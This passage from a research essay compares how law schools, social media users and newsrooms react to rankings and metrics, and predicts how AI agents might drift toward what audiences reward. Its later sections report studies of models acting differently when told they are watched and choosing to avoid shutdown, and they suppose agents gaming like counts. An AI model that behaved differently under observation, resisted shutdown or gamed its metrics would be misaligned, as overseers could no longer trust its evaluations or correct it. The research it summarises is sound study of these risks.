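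Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022) excerpts an analysis of all law school applications from 1989 to 2017. The analysis found strong preferences for Yale, Stanford and Harvard and weaker ones for the rest of the top 20. For all but the very top schools, it could not rule out that admitted students liked neighbouring schools in the ranking equally. This is consistent with Sauder and Lancaster's finding that each place in the ranking had a small effect. It also suggests that deans were sometimes competing over differences that few applicants noticed.

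### When several rankings compete

Law schools had one dominant ranking, while several publications rank business schools. Espeland and Sauder interviewed business school administrators for comparison, and Sauder and Espeland (2006) argued in *Strength in Numbers?* that having multiple rankings has advantages. A dean whose school falls in one list can point to another where it rose. Since the lists use different formulas, no single set of numbers defines a good school, and a school gains less by gaming any one list.

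Competition among rankings does not remove the pressure on schools. Sauder and Lancaster cite research by Elsbach and Kramer (1996), who found that even small changes in business school rankings provoked identity crises within the schools. A school with several scores can also publish only the flattering ones. Luca and Smith collected the rankings that 240 leading American business schools displayed on their websites, and they note that schools have a strong incentive to be strategic about which rankings they display. A ranking on a school's website is therefore likely to be better than the school's average.

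### The law schools withdraw

In 2021, Espeland saw no sign that anything would meaningfully disrupt the rankings. In November 2022, Yale Law School announced that it would stop supplying data to U.S. News. Its dean, Heather Gerken, wrote that the rankings discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers, offering need-based aid and admitting working-class students, according to Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Takes Aim at Top Law Schools Amidst Rankings Boycott*. 2Civility's *U.S. News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott* reports that other deans agreed that the ranking favoured aid based on test scores. Espeland and Sauder's interviewees had described the same shift in scholarship money more than fifteen years earlier.

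Stanford's dean similarly said that rankings did not substantially affect the school's own conduct but was worried about their effect on legal education as a whole. In a statement reported by Higher Ed Dive, another dean objected that U.S. News did not check the figures schools sent in and called this "an unregulated opportunity for manipulation." By 10 February 2023, 42 law schools had withdrawn, according to TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard*.

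U.S. News kept ranking the boycotting law schools. It dropped measures that only the schools could supply, including spending per student and graduates' debt, and used figures that the ABA publishes. It also met some of the deans' demands by giving full credit for certain long-term public-service fellowships and for graduates who went on to further study (ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts* describes both sets of changes). Dropping spending per student stopped rewarding schools for spending money regardless of the result. The fellowship credit is riskier, since schools had previously raised their employment figures by paying their own graduates. Requiring the fellowships to be long-term should make that practice more expensive.

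The new formula changed which numbers schools had reason to try to improve. In the 2024 ranking, employment and bar passage made up 58% of the score, up from 20% under the old formula. Reputation fell from 40% to 25%, and selectivity from 25% to 10%. Frye and Ryan argue that the newer components vary more from year to year. They suspect, though they offer no direct evidence, that U.S. News wanted this volatility because schools pay attention to a ranking that changes.

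Large swings have continued. Miami and Louisville each rose 22 places in the 2026 ranking, while Willamette fell 18, according to LSAT Demon's *2026–2027 US News Law School Rankings Are Out*. ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* reports that the biggest rise within the top 20 was only five places, and that Yale, which had long ranked first, now shares second place with Chicago.

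The boycott led U.S. News to change its formula, but it did not get the schools off the list. Some commentators blame the withdrawals for the ranking's loss of credibility. TaxProf Blog's *Law School Boycotts Made the U.S. News Rankings a Joke* (2025) reproduces an argument that the old list was useful and that the changes made in response to the boycott spoiled it. U.S. News later disregarded the peer surveys of schools that were still boycotting. Above the Law's *U.S. News Law School Rankings Makes Its Smartest Methodological Change* praises that decision.

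### AI developers and the chatbot leaderboard

Companies that build AI models also compete in public rankings. One of the most prominent is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to give each AI model a score. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, a model with a 17-point lead would win about 52% of votes.

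*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena's ranking using about 2 million of its comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models in the ranking, and they began the audit after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than rivals' models. They found that Arena let developers test several unreleased versions of a model anonymously and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

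When a company selects a model by audience reaction before launch, luck alone can raise the score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena disputed much of this in *Our Response*. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. Margins like those in the experiment imply a standard error of about 11 points. By a rough calculation, choosing the better of two identical copies would then raise the published score by 6 points on average, and choosing the best of 27 would raise it by about 22.

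Arena's better argument is that a score that was high by chance drifts back, because Arena keeps collecting votes on a model after release. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero afterwards. It also objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. Their figures lend this some support, since they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. The programmer Simon Willison was unconvinced by Arena's first public reply because it didn't address what he calls the paper's most interesting point, the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best score.

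Arena holds that it is good to help developers find their best models, but more votes cannot show whether the chosen version is better in a wider sense. If 27 versions really differ, the winner is the one Arena's voters like most, and collecting more votes would not change that. Singh and colleagues tested how far a model could adapt to these voters by training versions of it on different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from none to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks.

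Arena replied that the result is weak evidence about human votes because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena ranking. But a correlation measured across ordinary models may weaken once developers train for the test, as Goodhart's law predicts. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can improve a model's score on one kind of test without much general improvement, but not how much any company's position depended on such training.

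A high rank on Arena might also help a developer earn the next one, much as a law school's rank helped it to recruit high-scoring applicants. Arena says that it shows the best models to users more often, to improve their experience. Developers who serve their models through their own systems can collect the requests, so more exposure gives them more data to train on, which may raise their models' scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than 30%. Nobody has measured how much a high rank raises a developer's later scores through this whole process.

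Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes the changes Arena promised in its reply. Arena keeps a public list of retired models and explicitly allows every developer to test multiple versions, subject to capacity. If a model collected votes before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer who wants a score published at an early release on Arena must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release to the public.

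Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withholding scores and a fixed limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. The 2026 policy sets no such limit. Developers still privately receive results for unreleased models, along with conversation data to help improve them, and can withdraw a model before its rating stabilizes.

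## Studies of people who see likes, shares and audience counts

People who post on social media get a new score, such as a count of likes or shares, with every post. Platforms record the posts and their scores, so researchers can follow thousands of people through millions of posts and check what each person did after a success or a disappointment. An AI agent that reads its own likes is in much the same position as these people.

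If an account's readers saw 10 angry posts in March and 20 in April, the owner may have posted twice as much of everything, or posted just as often but more angrily. The platform may also have ranked angry posts higher in the feed while the owner posted as usual. Likes could have caused any of these changes, and most studies can rule out only some of the alternatives.

### The pace of posting

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether people post more often when their posts bring more likes, as a rat in a Skinner box presses a lever more often when pressing brings more food. They analysed just over a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

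In their model, a person decides how long to wait, τ, before posting again. Posting again quickly takes effort, which costs C/τ. Waiting has a cost too, because the person could have been collecting likes in the meantime. That cost is R̄τ, where R̄ is the rate of reward the person has come to expect. A post that brings a reward of R then has a net value of

δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

δ is largest when the wait is √(C/R̄). If C is 4 and R̄ is 1, the best wait is 2 days. If R̄ rises to 4, the best wait is 1 day, so someone who expects four times the reward should post twice as often.

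In the model, the person adjusts their typical wait after each post instead of calculating a square root. Individual waits vary at random. If the latest wait was longer than the one before, the typical wait gets longer when δ is positive and shorter when δ is negative. R̄ also rises or falls with δ.

This model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which likes had no effect. When the expected reward was high, users waited about 18% (roughly eight hours) less between posts on Instagram than when it was low, and 8% to 18% less on the forums. One cluster of users barely responded to likes.

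However, the model infers R̄ from a person's past waits as well as their past likes, so posting in bursts could explain part of the association. Lindström and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the model. In all four datasets, past likes and past waits together predicted the next wait better than past waits alone.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the researchers varied the order. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce. This is better evidence than the Instagram records that likes affect how often people post, though 25 minutes of posting memes to strangers may not resemble years of posting to friends.

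The rival model in the main analysis was easy to beat, since it assumed that each person had one constant average wait between posts. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by comparing seven models on data from 2,696 Twitter users. One of these models assumed that people repeat their recent pace out of habit. A model combining reward learning and habit fitted best, both in a first sample and in a second with a preregistered analysis. It also fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Likes still mattered, because people posted again slightly sooner after an unusually well-liked post, while simulated users without reward learning did not. Frequent posters relied somewhat more on habit.

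A follow-up to the 2021 work, *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024), gave less consistent results. It fitted the same model to 16,613 Instagram users and found that adolescents' learning rate, which measures how strongly each post's likes change later behaviour, was 44% higher than adults'. This difference was tiny compared with the variation between individuals. The method also estimates individuals' learning rates poorly. On simulated users with known rates, its estimates correlated with the true rates at only 0.18.

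In one experiment, 194 people saw their likes drop from about 30 per post to between 6 and 18. Adolescents' mood fell more than adults' did. The researchers report no difference in the pace of posting, but the test they report only compared the drop's effect on the two age groups, so posting may still have slowed in both. Everyone also received more likes in the first half of the experiment, so growing familiarity with the task could have hidden an effect.

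All these studies measure the timing of people's posts but not their content. If likes only made people post more often, an angry person would publish more angry posts and a gardener more pictures of gardens, but neither would change what they say.

### Learning to express outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a program on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to recognize moral outrage. They defined this as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. The program matched the human labels 75% of the time. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the other half about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane.

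Brady and colleagues tested whether people expressed more outrage on days after their outraged tweets had drawn more likes and shares. Because likes on any kind of tweet make people tweet more, they adjusted for how much each person tweeted and for the feedback on tweets without outrage. This partly separates a change in what people say from a change in how often they say it.

The effect was small, with a doubling of feedback on a person's outrage leading that person to express 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Brady and colleagues argue that such effects could add up over time and across a network, though they did not measure this. They also argue that politicians with many followers can receive far more than double their usual feedback. People with longer histories on Twitter responded less to recent feedback, and Brady and colleagues suggest that these people had already made their larger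 adjustments.

News could produce the same pattern without any learning. A scandal that lasts two days will bring more likes for outrage on the first day and more outrage on the second. The result held when the researchers adjusted for events that affected everyone on a given day, but this adjustment would not account for a quarrel within one person's circle.

Two experiments with 120 people each tested whether likes cause people to change what they share. Participants first scrolled through a feed of 12 political tweets. Then, 30 times, they chose to share either an outraged tweet or a neutral one and saw how many likes it received. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average for everyone, and participants chose them more often over time. In the second, whichever style made up most of the opening feed earned more likes. Participants who earned more likes for neutral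 tweets learned to choose those.

The researchers told participants to learn what their new network liked, and offered a possible bonus that depended on the likes they collected. The experiments therefore show that people can learn what an audience rewards when they have a reason to. They are weaker evidence of how much people care about likes when they aren't paid for them. Participants also chose between finished tweets rather than writing their own.

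The opening feed strongly affected participants' choices before they had received any likes. After scrolling through mostly outraged tweets, they chose outrage the first time at odds of about 5 to 1. They then learned less from the likes, presumably because they already knew what people in the network liked. On Twitter, too, people whose contacts were more politically extreme expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and responded less to feedback, though people may choose extreme contacts because they are already outraged. If the experimental result holds outside the experiment, people could still copy the tone of the posts around them when like counts are hidden.

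### Politicians who are rewarded for rudeness

Members of the US Congress became ruder on Twitter between 2009 and 2019. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) scored 1.29 million of the members' tweets with a program that estimates, from 0 to 100, how likely a reader is to find a text rude or disrespectful. The average score rose 23%, from 11.8 to 14.5.

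When the researchers compared each politician's tweets with that politician's own average, about 70% of the yearly rise in incivility remained, so most of it did not come from voters replacing polite politicians with rude ones. Tweets by ordinary Americans also became ruder over the period, but allowing for this did not remove the rise among politicians. Incivility did not increase in speeches on the floor of Congress, where there is no like button.

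Uncivil tweets drew more attention. The researchers estimated that a tweet scoring 10 points higher for incivility than another would get about 26% more retweets and 23% more likes. Because the estimate uses a logarithmic scale, a tweet scoring 100 would get about ten times as many retweets and eight times as many likes as one scoring 0. Hardly any tweets come near 100, so the usual difference was smaller.

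Frimer and colleagues tested whether politicians learned from the likes they received by dividing each politician's tweets into blocks of 50. For each block, they measured how steeply likes rose with incivility, then checked the next 50 tweets. Politicians were more uncivil after blocks in which likes had risen unusually steeply with incivility, even after accounting for how uncivil they had already been. The result was the same for retweets.

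This is good evidence on the order of events but weaker evidence on their cause. A bitter political fight could make followers keener on attacks and the politician angrier. Tweets about Donald Trump accounted for part of the rise, which suggests that politics itself played a role.

In the same paper, an outside panel rated the tweets, and those with more likes tended to get worse ratings, which matters for anyone who reads likes as approval. Frimer and colleagues think this is because rude tweets reach more people. If 1,000 people see a polite tweet and 5% of them like it, it gets 50 likes. If a rude tweet is passed on until 10,000 people see it, it gets 200 likes even if only 2% of them like it. Consistent with this, uncivil tweets had fewer likes per retweet than civil ones. People seem to have passed on the uncivil tweets because they were entertaining.

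Two of the researchers, Matthew Feinberg and Jeremy Frimer, also studied whether incivility makes people want to hear more from a politician. According to PsyPost (2023), they compared the incivility of Trump's and Joe Biden's tweets with the number of followers each gained the next day, and had 1,479 people read civil or uncivil statements by politicians. Incivility may catch people's attention but leaves them less interested in what the politician says next, according to a summary published by SPSP, a professional society for psychologists. A politician who followed the like counts would have concluded that incivility makes people more interested.

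### What the first vote does to the rest

Early likes also influence later ones. People usually see a post's score before they vote on it, so a high score may reflect a good post or just a lucky early vote. To separate the two, researchers have to assign votes at random.

*Social influence bias*, by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, describes an experiment on a news website where readers vote on one another's comments. Over five months, the researchers randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. A fake positive rating made later readers 32% more likely to vote for the comment. The effect accumulated, raising these comments' final ratings by 25% on average, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library. Fake negative ratings did not have the opposite effect, because readers tended to correct them.

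Part of the rise came from changed opinions and part from greater turnout, since a manipulated comment attracted more votes of every kind. The effect varied with the topic and with whether the opinions came from friends or enemies. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a final score depends on the order in which votes arrived.

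The experiment followed the voters and did not track what the commenters wrote afterwards. But it shows that votes can be an unreliable guide for writers who try to learn from them. One early vote can make the final scores of two equally good comments differ by a quarter, and a writer who compares them will look for the cause in the writing. The problem is worse with undeserved praise, which lasts longer than undeserved criticism because voters correct negative votes.

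On the discussion site Reddit, votes also help decide where a post appears. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes an experiment by the computer scientists Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger. Every two minutes for five months, their program found the newest post and randomly voted it up, voted it down or left it alone. They concluded that the site needed defences against vote manipulation. The experiment tests the total effect of a vote, but it can't separate the effect of readers following the crowd from the effect of the site showing the post to more people.

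### After a successful Reddit post

*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) examines what happened to people after their Reddit posts scored well. It uses 11 million posts made in 2020, taken from the 100 communities that gave out the most "gold", a paid award that Reddit has since discontinued. It compares people whose post scored in the top quarter for its community with similar people whose post scored in the bottom half.

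The groups were similar in how often they had posted, what scores they usually got, how old their accounts were and what words their posts contained. Lambert and colleagues compared how each group's behaviour changed between the two weeks before the post and the two weeks after it, which removes any steady difference between the groups. Cohen's d in the table gives the size of each effect relative to the ordinary variation between people, and by convention a value of 0.2 is small.

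| Outcome over the next two weeks | Change after a highly upvoted post | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of later posts | 57% higher | 0.14 |
| Posts per day | 2.2% more | 0.04 |
| Posts removed by moderators per day | 2.6% fewer | −0.02 |
| Difference in text from the successful post | 0.3% greater | 0.01 |

Lambert and colleagues interpret the higher scores and fewer removals as evidence that people made better posts. But people posted only slightly more often, and their text became very slightly less similar to the post that had succeeded, so neither posting more nor imitating that post explains the 57% rise in score. The posts may have improved in ways that comparing text doesn't detect, which is plausible because many posts on the site are pictures with a short title.

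They may also not have learned anything from the success, because posts do not reach the top quarter at random. Somebody who has just found a popular subject, or whose subject has just come into fashion, will have several successful posts in a row even if the votes have no influence. Matching people on their past scores does not remove this problem, because the change happens at the moment of the first successful post. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that such changes could affect their results and suggest true experiments as the next step. The researchers also could not tell whether the posters had seen their scores.

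After a post did well, new users increased their posting more than established ones and stayed closer to the text of that post. People who already received high scores gained less from another success. Lambert and colleagues cite similar work on *The New York Times*, where a badge that editors gave to good comments most improved the later comments of first-time recipients.

Findings also differ on whether people copy their successes. *The Language of Approval* (2025) cites research in which people whose posts suddenly went viral then posted much more often and made their later posts more like the viral one. The size of the reward may explain the difference, since a post could reach the top quarter of its community with an unremarkable score, while people are unlikely to overlook going viral. Criticism may not have the opposite effect of praise. Lindström and colleagues cite a 2014 study in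 which people wrote worse posts after receiving negative votes, although a simple theory of learning from reward would predict better ones.

### Newsrooms with live audience figures

Journalists at online publications can see how many people are reading an article, how long they stay and how they found it. Unlike most people on social media, they have editors who see the same figures and decide what to publish. For the book *Metrics at Work* (2020), the sociologist Angèle Christin spent four years studying American and French online newsrooms and conducted over a hundred interviews with their writers. In an article for LSE, Christin writes that she followed journalists through their days in Paris and New York, listened to what they said about traffic, and interviewed them repeatedly.

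Click counts put different kinds of news stories on a common scale, a process called commensuration, much as rankings had done for law schools. An investigation and a celebrity story had once been hard to compare, but Christin told Stanford News (2018) that a single number now allowed the comparison and that this changed the hierarchies between journalists.

Christin compared an American newsroom with a French one and found that traffic figures affected them differently, according to a summary in The Society Pages. The American editors relied heavily on traffic and often set targets for it, while their writers paid less attention and did not let the numbers affect how they saw themselves as journalists. The French editors gave the figures less weight and sometimes called reliance on them a threat to journalistic integrity. Their writers watched the numbers closely, and some said a good or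 bad result affected their mood or their decisions about what to report.

Christin attributes the contrast to the different histories, practices and norms of journalism in the two countries. People in the same newsroom also interpreted clicks differently, so they did not all draw the same conclusion about what to do when traffic fell. The comparison covers only two newsrooms, so other differences between them, such as their finances or managers, could explain some of the result. Fieldwork like this is also much better at showing how people reason about a number than at measuring how many articles changed because of it.

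In the New York newsroom, the audience could still shape what the site published, because editors acted on the figures that writers ignored. Similarly, an operator might choose an agent's instructions by the likes they bring in, without showing the agent those likes. In the Paris newsroom, writers let the figures influence their work, although editors disapproved. Someone who studied only the writers would have found a strong response in Paris and a weak one in New York, and could easily have missed the editors' role in both.

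Managers can also decide who sees the numbers. The sociologist Caitlin Petre did fieldwork at Gawker Media and *The New York Times* and found that Gawker displayed its traffic figures prominently in the office, while the *Times* restricted reporters' access to its own. Petre and Christin later wrote *Making Peace with Metrics*, about how journalists come to terms with such figures.

Pay can make traffic figures harder to ignore. Christin (2014) noted that many publications were introducing traffic-based bonuses, and concluded that no single way of handling the figures would suit every newsroom. With a bonus, the differences in interpretation found in New York and Paris matter less, because even a writer who thinks clicks measure nothing important has a reason to want more of them.

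## What the human evidence predicts for AI agents

If public AI agents respond to their reception as people and institutions do, the studies of law schools, social media users and newsrooms suggest six changes to look for.

1. The agent puts more effort into whatever form scored well. Law schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, and Twitter users expressed slightly more outrage after their outrage drew likes. The evidence is mixed, since Reddit users did not copy their own successful posts. A researcher could test an agent by adding likes at random to some of its posts. If it then made no more posts of the boosted kind, the prediction would be wrong.

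2. The agent's persona narrows to what the count registers. Law schools that trained public-interest lawyers had reason to become more like the others, because the ranking formula gave their mission no credit. Suppose an agent has instructions to write about birds and local history, but only the birds draw likes. The prediction fails if history keeps its share of the posts. It also fails if history fades just as fast in a copy that can't see its likes, because language models can become repetitive for other reasons.

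3. The agent games the count, as law schools did when they hired their own jobless graduates until the reporting date. An agent might ask for upvotes or trade follows. Such requests prove little by themselves, because models train on text in which people constantly ask for likes. If agents without a visible score ask just as often, the score is not the cause.

4. The audience expects a character, rewards it and so produces it. A law school that fell in the rankings could lose strong applicants and donations, and then become worse. Similarly, readers who think of an agent as a rebel might like only its rebellious posts. It would count against this prediction if copies of one agent stayed alike in front of audiences with different expectations, or if the character was complete before anyone had responded.

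5. The agent treats random differences in counts as lessons. Law schools reacted to meaningless changes in rank, and a single fake vote raised the final ratings of online comments by a quarter. Suppose an agent writes ten posts in each of two equally good styles, and likes average 10 per post with a standard deviation of 10. About half the time, luck alone will put one style ahead by at least 3 likes per post. The prediction fails if an agent that receives random counts mostly notes that it sees no clear difference.

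6. Accuracy and civility fall where their opposites draw attention. Members of Congress became ruder on Twitter, where rudeness drew more likes and shares, but not in floor speeches. The part about accuracy has less support from these studies. It rests mainly on the arithmetic of selection, in which false claims spread if they are more common in popular kinds of post. Agents that stayed equally accurate and polite whatever their community rewarded would refute the prediction.

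Predictions 1, 2, 3 and 5 are inferences from the human evidence. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of agents on Moltbook, examines a question close to prediction 2, whether upvotes lead agents away from their stated personas. It cites the research on people by Muchnik and Lambert. Other researchers have explored versions of prediction 4 for AI, mostly as looping effects. Prediction 6 resembles the concern in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), for which El and Zou trained language models to compete for simulated audiences and checked the results for misrepresentation and disinformation.

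### How agents differ from people

A dean could hardly avoid hearing about the school's rank, but an agent may never learn its scores or may forget them at once. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes agents that scroll through a social media feed while playing invented users. The software sends each post to the language model separately, with no record of what the agent did before. The instructions require the agent to like something, follow someone or open the replies at least once every five posts, but it cannot keep count, so the rule only encourages it to do these things. An agent built this way could not learn from the likes it received, even if it saw them.

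Agents also have no livelihood to protect, whereas some associate deans knew colleagues who had lost their jobs over poor numbers. But an agent needs someone to pay for its computer and set its policies, and that person can switch it off. Underwood (2026), in *The marionette theater of AI*, compares such agents to a witch's familiars because they depend on a human patron. Some builders also supply an artificial reward. *AI Agents on (in?) the Atmosphere* (2026) describes Strix, an agent that keeps a permanent log of "wins", which its builder calls "synthetic dopamine". A win need not be a popular post, but if the agent counts popular posts as wins, the log gives it an ongoing reason to write more of them.

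An agent's training might make it resist its audience's influence. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found language models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training. However, that research concerns changes to a model's weights, so it does not show that a model would ignore likes and comments in its context.

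Training may also predispose agents towards what is popular. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) argues that AI-generated art has mass appeal directly because models are trained on human ratings, which teaches them to produce what people like. If so, a new agent may already write much as its audience would prefer. A researcher who found no drift after launch could then wrongly conclude that the agent was indifferent to approval, when training had already disposed it to please.

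Other differences could make agents more reactive than people. U.S. News ranks law schools once a year, while Strix runs every two hours and could in principle change its approach 12 times a day. In the earlier worked example, provocative posts went from rare to dominant in ten rounds, which would take ten years at the pace of the law school rankings and 20 hours at the pace of Strix. A real agent would have to wait for the likes to arrive, or it would be learning from very small samples, which would worsen the problem described in prediction 5.

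Agents can also copy lessons exactly. Anyone who loads Larry's published notes into another agent passes on the guess that one video was "too aspirational". If a hundred agents follow that guess, their agreement could be mistaken for independent confirmation.

Finally, operators can discard agents that fail to draw attention. Suppose they run 90 careful agents and 10 provocative ones, none of which changes its behavior. Each month they delete 60% of the careful agents and 20% of the provocative ones, then replace them with copies of the survivors, in proportion to the survivors' numbers. The ratio of provocative to careful agents doubles every month, so the provocative share rises from 10% to 47% in three months. Because a platform can become more provocative without any agent reacting to its reception, researchers have to follow the same agents over time to find reactivity, as Frimer and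 colleagues did with politicians.

### When reactivity should appear

An agent's scores can't affect it directly unless they enter the model's context or training. A score that appears only in the context has no effect after the session ends, so a lasting change requires the score to be saved for later sessions or used in training.

The signal should also matter to a goal or have some consequence. This condition is less strict, because a model might still respond to praise without a goal, by imitating how people in its training text respond to it. But without a goal, it is unclear what the agent should do when it learns that a post got 12 likes. Kaidesoja discusses Campbell's law, a close relative of Goodhart's law, alongside the research on rankings. Campbell's law supports this condition because it holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt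 it.

The agent does not have to meet all three conditions itself, because its operator or developer can see the signal, remember it and act on it instead.

| Agent and signal | Who sees it | Where it stays | What depends on it | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larry, video views | The agent | Its log of experiments | Its marketing goal | Strong |
| Void, replies | The agent | Its memory, if it saves them | No set target | Possible, but hard to predict |
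| Void, likes | Its operator and the public | Outside the agent | Whatever the operator decides | None, unless the operator acts |
| Moltbook agent, karma | The agent | Its memory, if it has one | Its operator's instructions | Varies between agents |
| GPT-4o, users' ratings | The developer | The weights, after training | The reward in training | Strong, in the next version |

Kaidesoja notes that the idea of reactivity assumes people who can reflect on others' expectations and adjust to them. Whether language models reflect in that sense is disputed, but the conditions above require only that an agent behave differently after different scores.

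### The effect of observation alone

If telling a model that somebody is watching were enough to change its behaviour substantially, a goal or a consequence would matter less. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) tested this in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* with 100 debates about whether AI is conscious, each between four agents running on GPT-5.2. The instructions differed only in their description of who was watching. The main measure was the rise in vocabulary variety (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) from the first round to the last.

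| What the agents were told | Average rise in variety | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| You are being monitored and evaluated, with no observer named | 24.2% | 1,208 characters |
| An AI system is monitoring and evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 characters |
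| Researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 characters |

For vocabulary, only the difference between the top and bottom rows remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between agents observed by researchers and agents with no observers was not significant. Agents with an audience wrote messages about 3% longer than the rest, a clear difference. Message tone, as scored by a program, did not differ significantly.

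Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that models adapt their style to the observer, and that their behaviour during audits may therefore be unusual. But the models used a less varied vocabulary with an audience and no monitoring than with no observers, so the results do not show that variety simply increases with the amount of attention. The reported replication is also open to question, because average rises in the two runs matched to a tenth of a point in three of the four repeated conditions. With 20 debates each, chance should usually have produced differences of a point or more.

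Research on whether models behave differently during tests is similarly mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) takes its name from the term for people changing their behaviour when they are observed. It reports experiments in which altering models' awareness of being tested changed their behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model and the task.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two further results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that models' written statements that they were being tested had little causal effect on their behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements were associated with safer behaviour in several models and caused one, Kimi K2.5, to refuse more requests on a safety test. None of this work gave agents likes or comments that favoured one kind of post over another, so it tests a more basic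 reaction than the six predictions describe.

### Looping effects

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effects" for cases where people change in response to how others classify them, which in turn changes the classification. Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds* gives the example of therapists who learned to look for a syndrome and began to find it, partly because patients started describing their distress in terms that fit the diagnosis.

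Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, applies Hacking's idea of looping to categories such as AI companions and virtual therapists. In existing accounts, software participates in these loops only indirectly, by affecting how people classify one another, and doesn't respond to being classified. Beyer argues that large language models participate directly, as "both classified and classifier", because they can discuss categories and respond to their social setting. Beyer bases this argument on observable behaviour and takes no position on whether models are conscious.

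A chatbot without memory can't carry a label such as "companion" into its next conversation, so an agent that saves notes about how people see it is a better candidate for a looping effect.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How anthropomorphic assumptions about AI identity might create confusion and suffering*, suggests how expectations could shape a model even without deliberate rewards. Because the model has learned to predict text, it responds in a way that fits people's assumptions about what it is. If a conversation resembles the plot of an AI safety paper, for example, the model may adopt a persona that suits it. According to the essay, people will find what they expect, whether that is an individual with stable goals or answers that depend on context. This makes the theory hard to test by talking to a model, since either result seems to confirm what the questioner believed.

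A slower loop runs through training data. People write about how AI systems behave, developers train new models on that writing, and the new models behave as the writing describes. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* lists this as a separate research area, with an estimated one to ten full-time researchers.

Tice and colleagues tested the last part of this loop by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the training text was artificial documents about AI systems that behaved badly or well. They then asked each model to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. A model trained only on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Documents about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, while documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

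The harmful effect was less robust than the beneficial one. On questions about situations the artificial documents did not cover, those about bad behaviour made no difference, while those about good behaviour still reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%. After further training in following instructions and refusing dangerous requests, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary model. The researchers did not test the full feedback loop, because they had other language models write the documents and did not study how the public would describe the resulting models.

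Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, might be part of a real feedback loop. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) presents 4,536 stories by 12 models as material for tracing how the persona passes from one model to another. Some stories were written with no special instructions and others with Sydney's original leaked instructions.

An audience can also produce the character it expects from an agent by writing the agent's posts itself. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that people drove most of the viral stories in which agents on Moltbook seemed to become conscious or start religions. Such posts would meet the audience's expectations without any change in the agents, so they are not evidence for prediction 4.

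### Audience capture

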